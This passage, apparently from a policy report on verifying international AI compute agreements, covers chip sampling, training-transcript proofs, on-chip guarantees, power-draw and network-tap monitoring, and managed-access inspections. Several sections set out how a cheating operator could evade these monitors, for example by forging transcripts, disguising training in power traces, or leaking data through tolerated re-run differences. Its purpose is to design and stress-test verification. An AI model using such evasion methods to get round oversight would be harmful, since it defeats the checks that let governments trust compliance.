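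Inspectors can also spoil the sample by taking whole servers for convenience. Pulling 38 servers gives them 304 chips, but the chips in one server usually work on the same job. If the misuse fills whole servers, the inspectors have made only 38 independent draws, and their chance of detecting it is 32%.

The formula also assumes that an inspector who examines a misused chip will recognise it. If the checks miss half of the misused chips, the chance of finding at least one in 300 draws falls from 95% to 78%. The chance of detecting a forbidden run that has already ended is close to zero unless the chips kept a secure log. Inspectors also can't draw a chip that the operator never listed.

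### Records and staff

Inspectors at today's sites have to rely mainly on paperwork and people for evidence of past work. An operator normally has job schedules, customer bills, repair tickets and electricity records. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to use these records, called compute accounting. The operator lists everything its chips did, the inspectors check enough of the list to trust it, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left for a forbidden run.

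In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 6.9 million of them, so it would be very hard to hide alongside declared work. A smaller run would be easier to hide. If inspectors can confirm only 90% of the chip-hours, the remaining 720,000 are enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's November 2025 draft.

The If Anyone Builds It draft requires an operator to switch off a site's chips if such gaps leave the agency without enough assurance about how they are used. Inspectors then keep checking that the chips stay off. A shutdown is much easier to verify than a claim about software, but it would be an expensive penalty for an honest operator with poor records.

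Staff interviews are probably most useful when inspectors base their questions on the site's records. If a log shows that a row of servers was down for two weeks of repairs, inspectors can ask three technicians separately what they replaced. It is harder for a manager to prepare everyone for questions this specific than for general questions about compliance.

### Shavit's scheme

A cheating operator can rewrite all of these records. Shavit's 2023 paper is the origin of the idea of checking them against evidence that the chips themselves save during training. It works like this:

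1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The operator stores the copy.
2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy and saves it on the chip or sends it to a server the inspectors trust. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, so the operator can't substitute other weights later.
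3. The developer keeps a training transcript containing the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights from regular points in the run, called checkpoints. It gives the inspectors hashes of all this.
4. Inspectors draw chips at random, check them for tampering and collect the saved hashes. For each one, the developer must name the transcript that explains it.
5. On machines that both sides trust, the inspectors pick some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, start from the earlier one and repeat the training up to the later one. They accept the segment if ‖W − W′‖ < ε, where W is the developer's later checkpoint, W′ is the inspectors' result and ε is a small tolerance.
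6. If the transcript holds up, the inspectors use it to work out whether the run broke a rule, for example on total compute or training data.

Steps 3 and 5 show that the declared run took place, but they can't rule out other runs, so the scheme also needs the snapshots. If a sampled chip holds a snapshot that fits no declared run, the developer has to explain it. The snapshots must come at random times because a cheating developer could otherwise load weights from a declared run just before each one.

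The sampling formula needs a small correction here, because a misused chip is useful to inspectors only if it has saved a snapshot. With an average of one every ten days, a chip has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days, so f shrinks by 5%. On this basis Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors must check each year for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end:

| Size of run | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 10 million chips |
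|---|---|---|
| 2.6×10²⁴ FLOP | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9×10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that catching runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 checks a year and about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Epoch AI more recently counted 20.2 million frontier chips. If all of them were three times as fast as an H100, the estimate would roughly double, which would still be a manageable number of inspectors.

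The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit. A snapshot from before a run passed the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped training at that point. An agreement can fix this by having inspectors look for runs of half the limit.

### Forged transcripts

The scheme builds on *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which uses saved checkpoints and partial re-runs to prove who trained a model. In an ownership dispute, the forger is usually a thief who lacks the original records and wants to spend less than the original training cost. But a state that breaks a treaty has the true records, wants to replace them with innocent-looking ones, and may be willing to pay for twice the computing. Shavit called the problem of catching such a forger "Proof-of-Training-Transcript" and left it unsolved.

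One simple forgery is to report a long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from random weights. Shavit would require every run to start with random numbers from a known generator, so that inspectors can reproduce them. The developer could also be required to commit to its settings and the order of its data before training, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) developed this defence and found that it rules out earlier forgery attacks.

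Advance commitment works for ordinary training on a fixed set of text. It is much harder in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training examples by attempting tasks, so the data doesn't exist when the run begins. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

Shavit also found no straightforward way for firmware to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Some chips would have to be exempt until someone found one, and a cheat would try to use those chips.

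### Why a re-run doesn't match exactly

Inspectors who repeat a segment honestly can still get slightly different weights. Chips store decimals with limited precision and round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in that order gives 1. If the chip adds −65,504 and 1 first, it gets −65,503, which the format can't hold and rounds back to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

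Different chips add numbers in different orders, which can change the result. Badash and colleagues ran the same short multiplication on two Nvidia chips and got 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. *EigenAI* (2026) compared language model outputs and found them identical in every test on the same type of chip, but in no test between an A100 and an H100. Software also affects the order, which can depend on how many requests a server is handling together, according to *DiFR* (2025). In training, each step starts from the previous result, so small differences can grow.

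To set a tolerance, inspectors can repeat the same honest training on different machines, measure how far the results differ, and accept any difference within that range. If they set the tolerance too tight, they will accuse honest developers, and if they set it too loose, a cheating developer can hide changes within it.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language, image-recognition and image-generation models using ten GPUs. It compared gradients, which give the proposed direction and size of the change to each weight, because later processing can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. It also set the boundary from the whole spread of differences, because a single total could hide a large change to a few weights.

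None of the five kinds of attack tested succeeded, including one designed to stay inside the tolerance. The checks added 14.3% to the computation. A boundary reused under changed conditions rejected honest work 0.055% of the time on average and 1.1% at worst.

Those error rates are low, but the chance of falsely rejecting an honest developer's work grows with the number of segments re-run. If the rates are per segment and the errors are independent, the sampling formula gives an inspector who re-runs 300 honest segments a 15% chance of at least one false rejection at the average rate, and a 96% chance at the worst rate. Inspectors should therefore re-run a failed segment again on different hardware before calling it a violation.

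Re-running 300 segments is feasible. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has 10,000 segments, re-running 300 of them takes 3% of the original computing, or about nine days on 1,000 H100s. This gives a 95% chance of finding a forgery that affects 1% of the run. That is ample for checking a limit on total compute, where a 1% error hardly matters, but it may not be enough for checking a ban on certain training data, because a developer could fit the forbidden material into far fewer segments.

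### What researchers have tested since 2023

Nobody appears to have tried the complete scheme, with snapshots, inspections and re-runs, on a frontier model. Su and colleagues tested re-runs, but in a setting where a customer pays a company to adapt an existing model. The customer publishes the whole task in advance, and the checkers need access to the training data. A government would be unlikely to accept those terms for its most valuable model.

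*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closer to a continuous transcript. Its system saves a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, adds it to a signed record and occasionally replays a step. For a model with 2 billion weights, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The practical version relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine, which Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot forge or alter. That assumption may be good enough for research leaderboards, the use they have in mind, but an intelligence agency would have the motive and the staff to reverse-engineer the program.

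In *SciCheck* (2026), a second party trains its own reference model under the same published plan as the first party. It re-runs segments of its own training to set the tolerance, then checks random segments of the first party's training. This is a sensible way to calibrate the test, but an inspectorate could seldom afford to train one frontier model to check another.

Other researchers are trying to do without a tolerance. Badash and colleagues worked out how several Nvidia chips round and add, and reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, did the same for a complete pass through a language model with 4 billion weights. The inspector needs to know the type of chip, the exact weights, how the operator divided the model among chips, the software versions and the number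 of requests in each batch. The re-run then passes only if it matches to the last bit. The rounding errors also reveal whether the operator used the hardware and software it declared.

Cankaya, who works at MIRI, reproduced a model answering questions, but training is harder to reproduce. Some training software adds numbers in the order they arrive, which no inspector can reconstruct. Developers can use fixed-order software instead. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. One common way of dividing very large models among chips still has no efficient fixed-order version. If someone develops one, an agreement should probably require fixed-order training, since avoiding arguments about whether a mismatch was innocent is worth a few percent of extra computing.

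The field is still at an early stage. In April 2026, Ansari rated proofs based on training transcripts as needing further research. A month later, researchers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) discussed a prototype for re-running a model's answers, but listed evidence about training as future work.

### What on-chip mechanisms would add

Inspectors today have to be let into the building and then trust records that the operator controls. Scher and Thiergart think better chips could reduce both problems. A secured chip could respond to location checks, keep signed records of its use, and compare the contents of its memory with the declared job.

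The most ambitious version is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a second processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions that pass between them. A tamper-proof case encloses both the chip and the processor. If anyone tries to open the case, the device wipes the secret keys it uses to sign statements, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

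The processors in a cluster could combine their records into one signed statement, for example that a model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or the model's design. They could also enforce a limit by halting any run that passed it. Owners might have to install approved firmware every three months to keep their chips working. That would allow updates to the rules, but also give whoever approves the firmware great power over other countries' computing.

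For this reason, the designers want the whole device to be open to examination and its supply chain to be acceptable to every party. Ansari also describes proposals under which a large run could start only after every party had signed for it. No prototype exists, and the designers would have to decide, as ship-boarding agreements do, whether to treat a party's silence as consent or refusal.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building the protections into new chips, attaching them to existing ones, or changing only the firmware or software. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one attachable version in less than two years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect specially made verification chips to take six to ten years to reach regulators. The estimates are compatible because, even after a device works in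 the laboratory, much remains to be done before data centres have millions of certified chips.

Inspectors would still visit in person. Baker and colleagues want chips to have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and want any tampering to leave evidence. Unless the chips are fully tamper-proof, inspectors would have to examine a random sample for that evidence. They could then learn something about the previous month's work from any chip that is intact.

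### What cryptographic proof costs

With a cryptographic proof, an inspector could check a computation without having to repeat it, see the model's weights or trust the operator's hardware. Anthropic's FlashProve, released on 2 November 2026, gives the best recent measure of the overhead of such proofs.

FlashProve is a system for proving which model produced a reply. The company that runs the model first publishes a fingerprint of its weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the reply can check the proof on an ordinary processor. Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), one H100 chip could prove about 110 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. A proof covering 1,024 tokens was about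 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check.

Producing the proofs with FlashProve took 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives about 72 times across the runs and 94 times at the heaviest load. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At FlashProve's speed, that would take about nine seconds.

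The prototype handles no more than 1,024 tokens at once and proves replies only from a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Ordinary services use decimals, so their replies can differ. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model's top choices, and none matched at every position. A company would therefore have to serve its customers the whole-number version rather than add proofs to its existing service.

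FlashProve does not prove how a model was trained, because its fingerprint covers only the finished weights. A model from a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would pass as easily as a lawful one. After auditing the training and approving a model's weights, inspectors could use FlashProve to check that the company was still serving that model, provided the company could also show that the whole-number version came from the approved weights.

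FlashProve's GPU time is only a rough guide to the time needed to prove training, which involves more kinds of calculation. At 70 to 95 times the original GPU time, proving every step of a 29-day run would occupy the same chips for another five and a half to seven and a half years. Inspectors could greatly reduce this by sampling steps at random. If a run had a million steps and they demanded proofs for only 300, the proofs would add about 3% to the computing at the higher ratio.

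Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a system of this kind in June 2026. Before training, the developer would commit to the model's design, data and starting weights. During the run it would publish hashes of intermediate results, while a device on the network recorded hashes of the traffic between servers. The auditor would then pick steps at random, and the developer would have to prove that its declared method produced the recorded values.

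Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the developer's training costs, whereas Baker and colleagues reported an overhead of about 500,000 times for earlier methods. The new estimate leaves out the cost of producing the proofs, so the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement. No one has yet measured the complete system. The design covers only the first stage of training, and only for models that use all their weights on every token. It does not cover reinforcement learning or the sparser models that many leading developers now use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and list 13 problems that researchers still have to solve.

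## Measuring what chips are doing from outside them

A three-day training run could start and finish between two inspections, but an instrument kept in the building would already be in place when the run began. Arms control has a precedent for continuous monitoring in the American inspectors stationed at Votkinsk, though a power meter would be less intrusive than thirty people.

AI chips already report their power draw, temperature and memory use, but these figures pass through the operator's software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) warns that an operator could invent them or replay old readings from permitted work. With better logging hardware, inspectors would have to trust the chip's designer instead. Neither China nor the United States has much reason to trust logs from chips designed in the other country. Examining the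 chip may not reveal tampering. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of its impurities, a change that would almost certainly not show up even under an electron microscope.

Inspectors can avoid relying on the chips if they measure them from outside with instruments from their own country. They can fit these instruments to data centres that are already running. Outside measurements provide less detail, because a power meter can't show which model the chips are working on. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* considered this lack of detail an advantage between rival states, since a coarse reading reveals fewer secrets. Of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include instruments outside the chips and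 five include tamper-proof cameras.

Baker and colleagues list six largely independent ways, which they call layers, to verify an agreement on large-scale AI:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps, which intercept data on the cables
- analogue sensors, which record physical quantities such as power
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each layer, if governments fully developed it, should be able to expose a violation on its own. Engineers could add taps and sensors to existing hardware, whereas they might have to replace chips that lack the right security features. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. In their scheme, sensors mainly help inspectors estimate how much computing took place. Newer experiments test whether the readings can also reveal what kind of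 work it was.

### Training and inference on a power cable

During inference, when a model answers a query, the chip passes data forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) conclude in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

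The optimiser update mostly moves data in and out of memory, which leaves much of the chip's arithmetic hardware idle and briefly lowers the current. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this dip was the clearest sign of training. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer relative of the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 open language models and 25 non-AI conditions, including an idle chip. They trained a program to sort the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and it was 97% accurate on models that weren't in its training data. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but the program did nearly as well with about 39,000, so inspectors could probably use a simpler instrument.

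The probe results come from a single chip, so they can't show whether the pattern holds on other types, but Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that it does. They tested nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the B200, using the chips' own readings, taken once a second. Over 1,404 runs, their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It also did well on types of chip that it had not been trained on. Because the readings come from inside the chip, the results hold only if nobody can tamper with the readings. For 49 workloads on a desktop computer, they did compare the reported power with readings from an ordinary smart plug.

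False alarms are also a problem. Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second periods without training. At that rate, a hall of 10,000 chips could produce nearly 900,000 false flags a day. Inspectors would have to wait for a pattern across many checks or chips before reacting.

Both teams also tried to disguise training. Their programs still caught most disguises, including most of those they had no examples of, but detection fell to between 43% and 88% for the hardest of these. Rahman and Tajdari's program caught every disguise once it had examples to learn from. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their weakest result to at least 98% with an extra rule, but they designed the rule for that disguise, so it might not work as well on others. Their disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. A 29-day run would then take between 40 and 94 days, which would give inspectors more time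 to notice it.

### Learning only the declared work

Inspectors don't have to anticipate every disguise if they learn what the permitted work looks like and treat everything else as suspicious. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle.

Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of this work, without using any examples of training. The model scores how unusual each five-second stretch of current is, with a new stretch starting every second. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the stretches in separate recordings of declared work would exceed it. An alarm begins when three out of five consecutive stretches exceed the threshold.

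On the test day, Kimpson hid training inside declared inference in 188 usable episodes, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, though Kimpson's count includes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm result is weaker than the detection result because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those 8.8 hours and generated text for only 28 minutes. The monitor raised no false alarms in that time, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,100 an hour in a hall of 10,000 chips. A large training run should set off thousands of chips together, so inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, but Kimpson tested only one chip. The model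 running on it had only 168 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than a model with a trillion.

An alarm shows that the work was undeclared, but not necessarily that it was training. The monitor was in alarm almost continuously during undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to what the IAEA calls an anomaly, which leads to an investigation before anyone makes an accusation. Alarms would fit well with a rule under which each one automatically triggers a request to the operator for clarification.

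### When the reference recording is wrong

The method relies on reference recordings, which inspectors make while the operator controls the chip. Some mistakes in the recordings are easy to notice. When Kimpson left idling out of all of them, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time.

If the recordings include training, however, the monitor can fail without showing it, because a broken monitor raises no alarm during declared work, just like a working one. It may classify training as normal, or the threshold may rise so far that training no longer exceeds it. When Kimpson added the equivalent of 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the threshold, detection of the hidden run that most resembled declared work fell from 100% to zero.

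Honest inspectors can also cause the monitor to fail silently. In another test, Kimpson used idling to set the threshold but left it out of the model's training recordings of normal activity. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

Inspectors can test the monitor by running some training on purpose. This exposed the mistake with idling, because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of the known training. It would not have exposed the added 90 seconds, because the monitor still caught more than 99% of ordinary training. Inspectors therefore need test runs that closely resemble the declared work. They also need to witness the original recordings and make sure the operator can't train a model during them, but Kimpson doesn't explain how they would do this. Warhead inspectors have a similar problem, because they have to know that a reference item is genuine before they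 compare warheads with it.

They would also have to record on several days, because a short recording from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. An operator that serves many models to many customers would have far more than three activities to declare, and Kimpson didn't test how the recording time would grow.

### How much work a meter can miss

Inspectors could also use a meter for compute accounting, by checking whether the declared work explains all the energy used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the total as:

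energy = (declared operations × energy per declared operation) + (hidden operations × energy per hidden operation) + overhead

The meter measures only total energy use, and the energy per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, it ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, mainly because of the number format. Even within one common format, it varied by a factor of two, depending largely on the data. Inspectors therefore have to accept a wide range of totals as consistent with honest reporting, and hidden work could fit inside that range.

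Kimpson and colleagues calculated the most hidden work that inspectors could fail to rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in its declared format. Each row of the table keeps the information from the rows above it:

| What inspectors know besides the meter reading | Hidden work they can't rule out |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% |
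| That any hidden work is one of two measured kinds of AI calculation | 7.1% |
| That the chip was never cold and unused during the period | 5.9% |

The first figure is above 100% because hidden work could use a faster number format. These figures are upper limits that real schedules may never reach. In a test on real hardware, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity without exceeding the total that an honest run could explain.

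The lower figures depend on information that inspectors may not have. Re-running helps only if they know the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet read reliably from outside, though an antenna beside the rack might eventually pick it up. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 100%. The third row requires an assumption about what a cheat would run, which inspectors can't check with a meter.

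Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the calculation to a whole data centre. But if 5.9% held for a hall of 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second, hidden work could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days and 10²⁵ in about 200. Both periods are shorter than nine months, the longest a training run can sensibly last. Inspectors would therefore have to study the pattern of the power draw as well as the total.

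### From one chip to a building

Under a real agreement, inspectors would probably put meters on racks or on the building's power supply, because putting probes on individual chips would mean opening every server. Such meters might take about ten readings a second, too few to show much detail within a training step. But the chips in a large training run compute together and then exchange results, drawing less power during the exchange, in a cycle that repeats only about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle because requests start and finish at different times.

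*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that uses a method from sonar to follow this beat even when it drifts. With five minutes of readings, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs while wrongly flagging 1% of inference. A meter that takes two readings a second is enough.

One of the eight disguises often defeated the program. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but a full day of readings was still enough to detect at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, a developer using this disguise also needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing to get an equally good model. Hiding the training of a large model this way would be expensive if the same held at that scale.

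All the power readings were simulated. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from research on electricity grids, but they had to choose how strongly inference power would fluctuate. They also assumed that the building's power equipment passes training's regular power fluctuations on to the meter largely unchanged. Other machinery with a one-second cycle could also trigger the program. The next step should be to record power use at a real data centre during a known training run, which would need an operator's cooperation but not a treaty.

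### Fingerprinting the traffic

A power meter can't show what data a developer used or what a model produced. Network taps come closer because data have to enter and leave the cluster over cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published a design in June 2026 for a device that all of this traffic would pass through. It works like this:

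1. The device replaces any spare fields in the packet headers and sends the packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the headers nor the timing can easily carry a hidden message. Where it needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them and neither can choose the result.
2. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
3. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors. The operator recalculates the hashes to make sure that nothing else has left.
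4. The operator stores the original traffic for as long as the agreement requires.
5. Inspectors later pick hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared work.

The two sides don't need a processor they both trust, because each checks the other's output with its own equipment. The splitters that copy the light contain no electronics. The simplest kind is two fibres with their glass cores fused together, which both sides can check with a microscope.

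If the operator's data match a hash, inspectors know that those data crossed the boundary at the recorded time. They still have to rerun the declared work to check whether it produced the data. As with sampling chips, a few thousand random checks would probably expose even rare misreporting.

The device is meant to keep the results of a forbidden run from leaving the cluster unnoticed, but it doesn't stop the run itself. It works only if the results have no other way out, so someone must also guard against hidden cables, radio signals and smuggled drives. Cankaya and colleagues leave that task to others.

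Some data could also escape through the device. If re-runs are allowed to differ slightly from the original results, an operator could hide information in a model's answers. For a cluster of 200,000 chips at full load, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst case of about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a terabyte in under three days. Requiring re-runs to match exactly would prevent most of this leakage.

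Nobody has built the device. A simulation in Python handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical data centre link, which carries 100 gigabits per second. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Much of the technology is already in use elsewhere. Deutsche Börse, which operates the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 network devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, according to Cankaya's working draft.

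The design suits inference better than training. A group of a few hundred chips can answer queries largely on its own, so a tap on its outside connection captures the relevant data. Cankaya expects that monitoring training will require either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster links inside it. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying whether splitters work reliably at those speeds. If a training run used several data centres, inspectors would also have to cover the links between them.

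### Guarding the instruments

The operator has more time to interfere with an instrument that stays in place for years. Cankaya's draft calls for continuous monitoring of who enters the building, which devices they touch and how the instruments are cabled. Both sides would inspect the splitters and other optical parts at random and sometimes take one to a laboratory. Several devices from different suppliers would process the same traffic, so a difference between their results would expose a fault or tampering.

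This protection relies on the cheating state wanting to stay hidden. Such a state can't switch off a tap without the inspectors noticing that the hashes have stopped. It would have to fake convincing results every time, and a single failure could expose it.

False alarms weaken the argument. A cosmic ray can corrupt a record, and software can misjudge an unusual job. One reader of Cankaya's draft pointed out that a cheat could keep the number of alarms within the normal range for false ones until inspectors learned to ignore them. Cankaya accepts that the two sides need an agreed procedure for deciding whether an alarm came from a fault or from cheating, but hasn't worked one out. Operators could make those decisions easier by running the instruments for several months before the agreement's limits took effect, so both sides knew how many alarms to expect.

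### Whose permission each instrument needs

Somebody has to open the server to install a power probe. Once it is in place, inspectors can observe power draw without the operator's cooperation, which is how Gargiulo and Kulp describe the signal. A foreign government's inspectors need the host state's consent even for a meter outside the building.

| Instrument | Where it goes | Who has to agree | Tested on |
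|---|---|---|---|
| Site power meter | The main supply cable | Host state, and the operator or grid company | Simulated power readings |
| Current probe | Power cables inside the servers | Host state and the servers' owner | One H200 |
| Reference recording for a probe | The operator's chips, with inspectors watching | Host state, operator and tenant | One H200 |
| Network tap | Every link in and out of the cluster | Host state, operator and tenant | A software simulation |

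The site meter is the easiest to arrange because the host state could order the grid company to install it on the grid side of the connection, perhaps without asking the operator. A network tap at Sines would need far more cooperation. Portugal would have to admit the inspectors, Nscale would have to reroute its cables, and Microsoft would have to let the operator store its traffic for later checks. In a data embassy, the state whose law applies inside would also have to agree.

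These permissions would have to last as long as the instruments stay. Technicians would need to return for repairs, and inspectors would need a secure line to receive the readings. Cankaya's draft leaves open how to install the taps securely and who should supply their power. The host could withdraw its consent or cut the line. An agreement should therefore set a deadline for restoring lost readings, measured in hours for the largest sites, and treat a missed deadline as a refusal of inspection.

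## Protecting secrets during an inspection

A host that lets foreign inspectors connect instruments to a data centre has to trust them to collect only the information they came for. At a site like Sines, inspectors measuring the size of a training run would be working close to the model's weights, the developer's training methods and customers' data. They would also see where power and cooling enter the building, which would be useful to anyone planning to disable it.

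A rival who steals a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. Training methods can be worth even more, because the rival can use them to build the next model. Customer data belong to people who never agreed to an inspection and may take their business elsewhere. Military work on the same chips can be enough for a government to refuse inspectors entry. Scher and Thiergart advise building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which costs little if planners do it from the start but doesn't help with existing sites.

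A foreign inspection needs the host's consent, so the host's fear of exposing secrets can stop it before anyone discusses methods. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that explains why arms control is so rare. States need access to judge whether a rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building, as they would in many data centres.

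### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites where the readings were unclear, and each visit was also a chance to spy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty wording.

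The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground nuclear tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections. Negotiators didn't complete a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996.

Daley points out that three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither number came from a seismologist. Opponents of a ban did have a real technical argument, because a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. Nobody was sure how practical this would be, so opponents could assume the worst and call the whole ban unverifiable.

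Daley expects the same dispute over AI, and gives the example of an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. The inspected government fears spying, so it limits the records it hands over. The gaps leave doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians and officials in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and increase the fear of spying. Better software can make this worse, because a program that finds forbidden training in a set of records may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspected government must also consider what future software could find in the same records.

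Inspectors can learn more about compliance without learning more secrets. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that code has an advantage over human inspectors. People remember what they see, but engineers can write a program that keeps only its result, and both governments can examine every byte of it before it runs. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated the approach by inspecting code together and then running it on private data from more than one organisation.

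The history of arms control also gives some reason for optimism. The United States and the Soviet Union once failed to agree on whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, but in 1987 they accepted 20 short-notice visits a year and 30 resident inspectors at a missile factory.

Harack's reply addresses the fear of spying well if the hardware running the code is secure, but Harack accepts that today's commercial protections probably wouldn't withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The reply is weaker on domestic opposition, because politicians would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley adds that inspection safeguards can't control what intelligence agencies learn by combining the results with other sources.

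### Managed access

Under managed access, inspectors and their host negotiate what the inspectors may see. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. Site staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours, and the host identifies anything sensitive that it considers unrelated to the suspicion.
2. The inspectors draw up a plan that begins with the least intrusive checks, and the host can suggest changes.
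3. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.
4. The host may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings or rooms to see instead of seeing them all.
5. Wherever the host limits access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way, such as by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.
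6. The inspectors don't keep any material that turns out to be irrelevant.

The host may not use these rights to hide a violation, but only the host knows what is under the covers, so a lot depends on step 5. Nobody has ever requested a challenge inspection, so governments have only rehearsed the full procedure. They began with national trial inspections while the convention was still a draft, and IAI, an Italian research institute, published a study on ways to protect confidential information, based on those trials.

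Much of this could work in a data centre. Inspectors would want to choose chips at random anyway. An operator could cover its racks and leave a slot over each serial number, so that inspectors could count the chips without seeing how they are connected. But covers don't help inspectors verify what the chips computed. The two sides would have to agree in advance on another way to prove that.

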